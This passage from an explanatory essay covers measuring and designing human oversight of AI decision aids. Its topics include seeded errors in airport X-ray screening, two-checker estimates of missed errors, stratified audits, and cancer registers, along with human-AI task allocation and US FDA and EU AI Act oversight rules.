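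A decline in doctors' own ability would matter most when the software misses a growth, because only the doctor can then catch it. Doctors might not notice the decline, because their results with the software on combine what they would have found alone with the growths the software flagged. Their detection rate could rise even as their own ability fell. Researchers found the Polish decline only because they looked separately at procedures done without the software.

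## Designing oversight when the truth comes late or never

Ordinary results can hide how many errors people miss. An organisation that wants to know how well its checkers are doing therefore often has to create its own feedback, for example by planting known errors or paying to establish the truth in a sample of cases.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that someone puts into the work on purpose. The organisation knows where it is, so it can measure the detection rate without knowing anything about the real errors.

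Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically add these images to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray image again with the threat removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

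Suppose checkers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors. Their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 82%. If they also found 35 real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, there were about 50 real errors and 15 remain. Across the confidence interval, the number remaining ranges from about 8 to 25. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 seeded errors.

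The calculation underestimates how many errors remain if seeded errors are easier to find than real ones. If checkers catch only half of the real errors, the 35 they found came from a total of 70, so 35 remain instead of 15.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much unrealistic images affect detection at one European airport by testing 83 professional screeners on 600 of its images. In about one image in six, the projected item lay at an unnatural angle to its surroundings, and screeners missed fewer of these items. The researchers estimate that without such images, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, made no clear difference. About 45% of images were unrealistic when the software projected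 threats onto loose items in a tray, compared with about 7% for bags, so the airport could avoid many unrealistic images by projecting threats onto bags instead.

Buser and colleagues found a larger gap when they compared projected threats with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items in nearly 1,200 covert tests. They caught a higher share of projected threats, and that share rose to around 90% over the four-year study. The projected threats may have been too easy, or the screeners may have learned to recognise them. The covert tests may also have been unusually hard, because the airport's own staff chose what to hide and where. Neither figure necessarily shows how many real attackers would get through.

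Projected threats helped identify the better screeners. A screener whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

Ranking individuals takes a lot of seeded errors, however. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners, and calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the earlier part of the study, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

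$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Doubling the number of threats to 200 therefore raises the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as the extra training that EU rules require for those who score too low. In the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324 projected threats, because most screeners caught nearly all of them and so their scores hardly differed. About 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324.

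The mix of seeded errors matters too. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of threats that represents the items screeners have to find. The same would apply to reviewers of a language model's reports. If every seeded error is a wrong date, the score measures how well the reviewer checks dates, and the reviewer may learn to check little else.

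A score based only on seeded errors also rewards people for rejecting everything. The airport's system couldn't measure the false rejection rate, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid. One remedy is to seed correct outputs that look suspicious, like the true but surprising statements in Peh and colleagues' test.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which should make people more willing to report one, so the measured detection rate may not hold after the seeding stops. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing in it was projected.

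Outside airports, removing the seeded errors may be the hardest part. A hospital that planted a wrong dose in its prescribing software would have to be certain that no patient received it. Seeding is also limited to mistakes that people can recognize. A hospital could seed a drug that the patient is allergic to, but not the worse of two reasonable treatments when no one can tell which is worse.

### Estimating missed errors from two checkers

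Two people who check the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed, even if nobody knows the truth in advance. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of errors that each person finds, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first checker finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The second checker has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second checker finds 60% of all errors, those 24 are 60% of the total, which is therefore 40. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

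Chance alone makes the total in this example uncertain by about five either way, although it can't be below the 36 errors already found. The method also assumes that everything the checkers reported was an error, so someone has to confirm their findings.

The most important assumption is that the checkers' misses are independent. Suppose the document contains 60 errors, and both checkers use an aid that makes 20 of them look correct, so neither checker finds any of those 20. Of the other 40, the first finds 75% and the second 60%, independently. They again find 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. They would conclude that four errors remain when there are actually 24.

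The same problem can arise without an aid, because some errors are harder for everybody. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each checker finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 55 errors on average, with about 42 or 43 in common, which gives an estimate of 71 errors in total. Together they find about 68, so they appear to have missed only about three errors when they have missed about 32.

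An organisation can reduce the first problem by having one checker work without the aid. If the aided checker misses many errors that the unaided one finds, m will be small and the estimate will rise. Errors that are hard for everyone to find will still make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum unless the checkers specialise. If one looks mainly at figures and the other at wording, they will find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them, and the estimate will be too high.

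### Random audits

Sometimes the truth can be found, but finding it for every case is too expensive. An insurer, for example, can't have experts reinvestigate every claim that software has assessed, but it can pay them to reinvestigate a few hundred. It has to choose these at random from all the assessed claims, including ones that nobody questioned. If it audits only the claims that customers or staff complain about, it gets the same selective feedback as a doctor who biopsies only flagged patients. The experts should also reach their own conclusion before they see the software's, because otherwise it may mislead them too.

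A simple random sample contains few errors when errors are rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates this with 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A representative sample of 100 would include only two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test set with 40 items of each type gives a steadier measurement, but evaluators then have to reweight the results to match the real proportions.

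Nobody knows before an audit which items are defective, so the auditor has to group them by something visible, such as the software's confidence. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims and can audit only 400.

| Software's confidence | Claims | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 90 |
| Low | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 400 | 22 | 190 |

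The estimated error rate is 1.9%. Dividing the 22 errors by the 400 audited claims would give 5.5%, which is nearly three times too high, because the audit oversampled low-confidence claims.

Nearly half of the estimated errors come from only two audited claims. Finding 2 errors in 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the high-confidence claims could contain from about 10 to 320 errors. Checkers are also least likely to look for these errors, and estimating their number precisely would take a much larger audit.

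However much an employer spends on an audit, it can learn how rejected applicants would have performed only by hiring some of them. If it hired a small random share of the applicants that its software advised against, it would find out how often that advice is wrong, but it would also make some bad hires.

### Outcome registers

Doctors can't biopsy a random sample of women with clear mammograms, but they can record who later develops cancer. A screening programme that links its records to a cancer register can find interval cancers, including those diagnosed at other hospitals. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, this would eventually reveal most of the ten cancers that the software left unflagged. The programme could then see that the software's detection rate was about 80%, which the biopsies alone couldn't show.

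Interval cancers are rare, so one clinic's records are of limited use. If new software raised a clinic's interval cancers from eight a year to ten, the clinic would probably need well over a decade of results to distinguish the increase from chance. A national register could do so much sooner by combining results from many clinics. But each result would still take a year or more to arrive, and the supplier may have replaced the software by then.

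Someone has to look at the old mammogram again to find out whether anyone made a mistake, but a reviewer who knows the woman developed cancer will find suspicious marks more easily. It is fairer to mix her mammogram with those of women who stayed healthy and see whether reviewers who don't know the outcomes pick it out.

### Reading first and referring disagreements

An organisation can require people to record their own judgment before they see the aid's, and send any disagreements to someone else. Answering first may help little if the same person then has to settle the disagreement alone.

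Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, and 60 of them have cancer. A radiologist and an aid each find 45 of the cancers, and their mistakes are independent. The radiologist also flags 4% of the healthy women, and the aid flags 6%.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 34 | 24 |
| Only one flags | 22 | 946 |
| Neither flags | 4 | 8,970 |

A third reader would look at 968 mammograms, just under a tenth of the total. If that reader judged all of them correctly, the programme would find 56 of the 60 cancers, compared with 45 for the radiologist alone. Recalling every woman on whom the first two readers disagreed would find the same 56, but would also recall 946 healthy women.

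The benefit shrinks if the radiologist and the aid tend to miss the same cancers. If each still found 45 but 42 of those were the same, they would disagree on only six cancers and both miss 12. The third reader could then raise the total to at most 48. Having fewer disagreements would look like a good sign, but it would partly result from shared mistakes. The programme therefore needs a way to check the cases on which the two agree, such as a register.

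If radiologists see the aid's marks before deciding, the aid can cause such shared mistakes. In the screening procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, readers weren't allowed to withdraw a recall after seeing the marks, but they could still put off deciding until they had seen them. Software could prevent this by hiding its marks until the reader has recorded a decision. It can't ensure that the reader searched carefully, though, and a reader who expects the aid and a colleague to catch mistakes may search less.

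Recorded first readings also provide a continuing measure of how well people do without the aid, which would have revealed a decline like the one in Poland. They supply the counts for the two-checker estimate as well. In the table, the radiologist and the aid each find 45 cancers, including 34 that both find, so the estimated total is about 60. The third reader should ideally give an opinion before learning who flagged the case, for the same reason that the first reader works without the aid.

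### Dividing the work between people and machines

Asking a person to review every output may not be the best use of their time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they updated in August 2026, developed a method for deciding which cases to give to people. Suppose an AI estimates that a statement has a probability x of being true, and that its estimates are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who has seen the estimate decides correctly. The highest accuracy available on that case is

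$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}$$

The organisation should therefore automate the case when V(x) is less than x or 1 − x, and otherwise give it to a person.

A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Automation can improve accuracy only when people give the AI's estimate too little weight.

To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 online participants each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw estimates of how likely each statement was to be true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They could search the web themselves, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following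 the AI.

In a second experiment, about 2,000 new participants tried several ways of dividing the work. The table adds the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, and people without its estimates otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, and people with its estimates otherwise | 74.9% |

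The best arrangement gave people only the cases on which the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's estimates for those cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A small effect makes sense, because an estimate near 0.5 contains little information. The arrangement also took people less than half as long as judging every statement with the AI's estimates.

In the first experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance that it was true. This may be a sensible way to save time, and it seems to have done little harm to their own judgment. Overconfidence was a larger problem. When participants reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise their accuracy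 by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. An earlier study of radiologists found that distrust of the AI was the main problem, so the result may not apply to professionals.

The updated paper also predicts results for a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. If people made every decision after seeing its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements but raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

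These small differences depend on the quality of the answer key. The researchers examined 20 of the AI's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. An improvement of 0.3 points is therefore too small to show that people would still add anything. The prediction also assumes that people would respond to the new AI's estimates as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's.

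The method needs known answers, which are missing when the truth comes late. The researchers used them to calibrate the AI and to measure V(x), and participants saw the correct answer after every statement. An organisation without such answers would first have to obtain some through audits. It would also have to keep auditing the automated cases, because nobody else would check them and the AI's accuracy could change. It might also want different thresholds, because the main analysis treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, whereas a hospital would not automatically send a patient home because an AI put the chance of cancer at 30%.

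### US rules on clinical software

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device only if users have a chance to check its recommendations. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the law but isn't legally binding.

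The FDA can regulate medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms, which rules out much of the diagnostic software discussed so far. It must work with medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

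For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient information.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. The guidance says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing a single conference paper from 2004. Cao's experiment on time pressure gives some further support. But time alone isn't enough, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment had no time limit and still made many errors.

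What counts as "time-critical" is also unclear. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth without defining the term. In the guidance's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid device regulation, while software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't.

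Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is different from verifying the recommendation. A doctor may understand how a model works and how accurate it was in trials without being able to tell whether it is right about a particular patient. Drug alerts are easier to verify, and the FDA suggests that they link directly to a trusted, up-to-date reference. The students had something similar, yet they often didn't look anything up. The legal criterion is whether the software is intended to make review possible. Testing is the only way to find out whether people review its recommendations and catch the mistakes.

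### The EU's human oversight requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

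These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Knowing that AI can be wrong is a modest safeguard by itself. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning to that effect clearly helped in one and barely helped in the next. An employer could meet an awareness requirement with a training course and still have reviewers who miss most of the system's errors.

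*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies. The first gives auditors a checklist based on Article 14, with questions such as whether overseers can interpret the output. This is fairly easy, but an organisation could tick every box without anyone detecting an error. The second tests how well the oversight works in practice, which is more informative but requires expertise in running studies with people. Such a test can use seeded errors or random audits.

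### Whether these rules ask too much of people

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the evidence that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that if a policy still promises that a person will catch the mistakes, a government can adopt a faulty algorithm with a false sense of security, and both the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

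Working conditions can make the problem worse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (comments listed by the University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025). Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, is similarly concerned about recent American policy, where keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard.

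Green proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard, rather than human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

One reply is that oversight works under some conditions and not others, so the task is to identify those conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its purpose of reducing risk. On their account, overseers must be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what happens and must intend to use that position well. A reviewer who can't stop the system, or can't tell what it is doing, doesn't meet the first condition. Whether overseers meet both conditions depends on the system's design, their own skills and motivation, and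 their working environment.

The experimental evidence partly supports this reply. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught most of the mistyped ones, so people can oversee AI to some degree. But they missed most of the errors that could be caught only by understanding the reporting rules. Many government decisions, such as whether someone is likely to commit another crime, are even harder to verify, and Green's criticism is strongest for those.

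Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official who can hear about their circumstances, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Oversight could be worth having for these reasons even if it made decisions slightly less accurate, as Agarwal and colleagues predict it would for fact-checking with a strong AI. But these reasons are separate from catching errors, so a government that relied on them would still need another protection against the algorithm's mistakes.

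Green and these critics disagree less about what should happen next, since Green's proposal also allows human oversight when there is evidence that it works. In practice, it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false rejection rate. A detection rate of 70% might be acceptable for a system that makes one minor mistake in a thousand cases, but not for one that wrongly denies benefits to one applicant in twenty.
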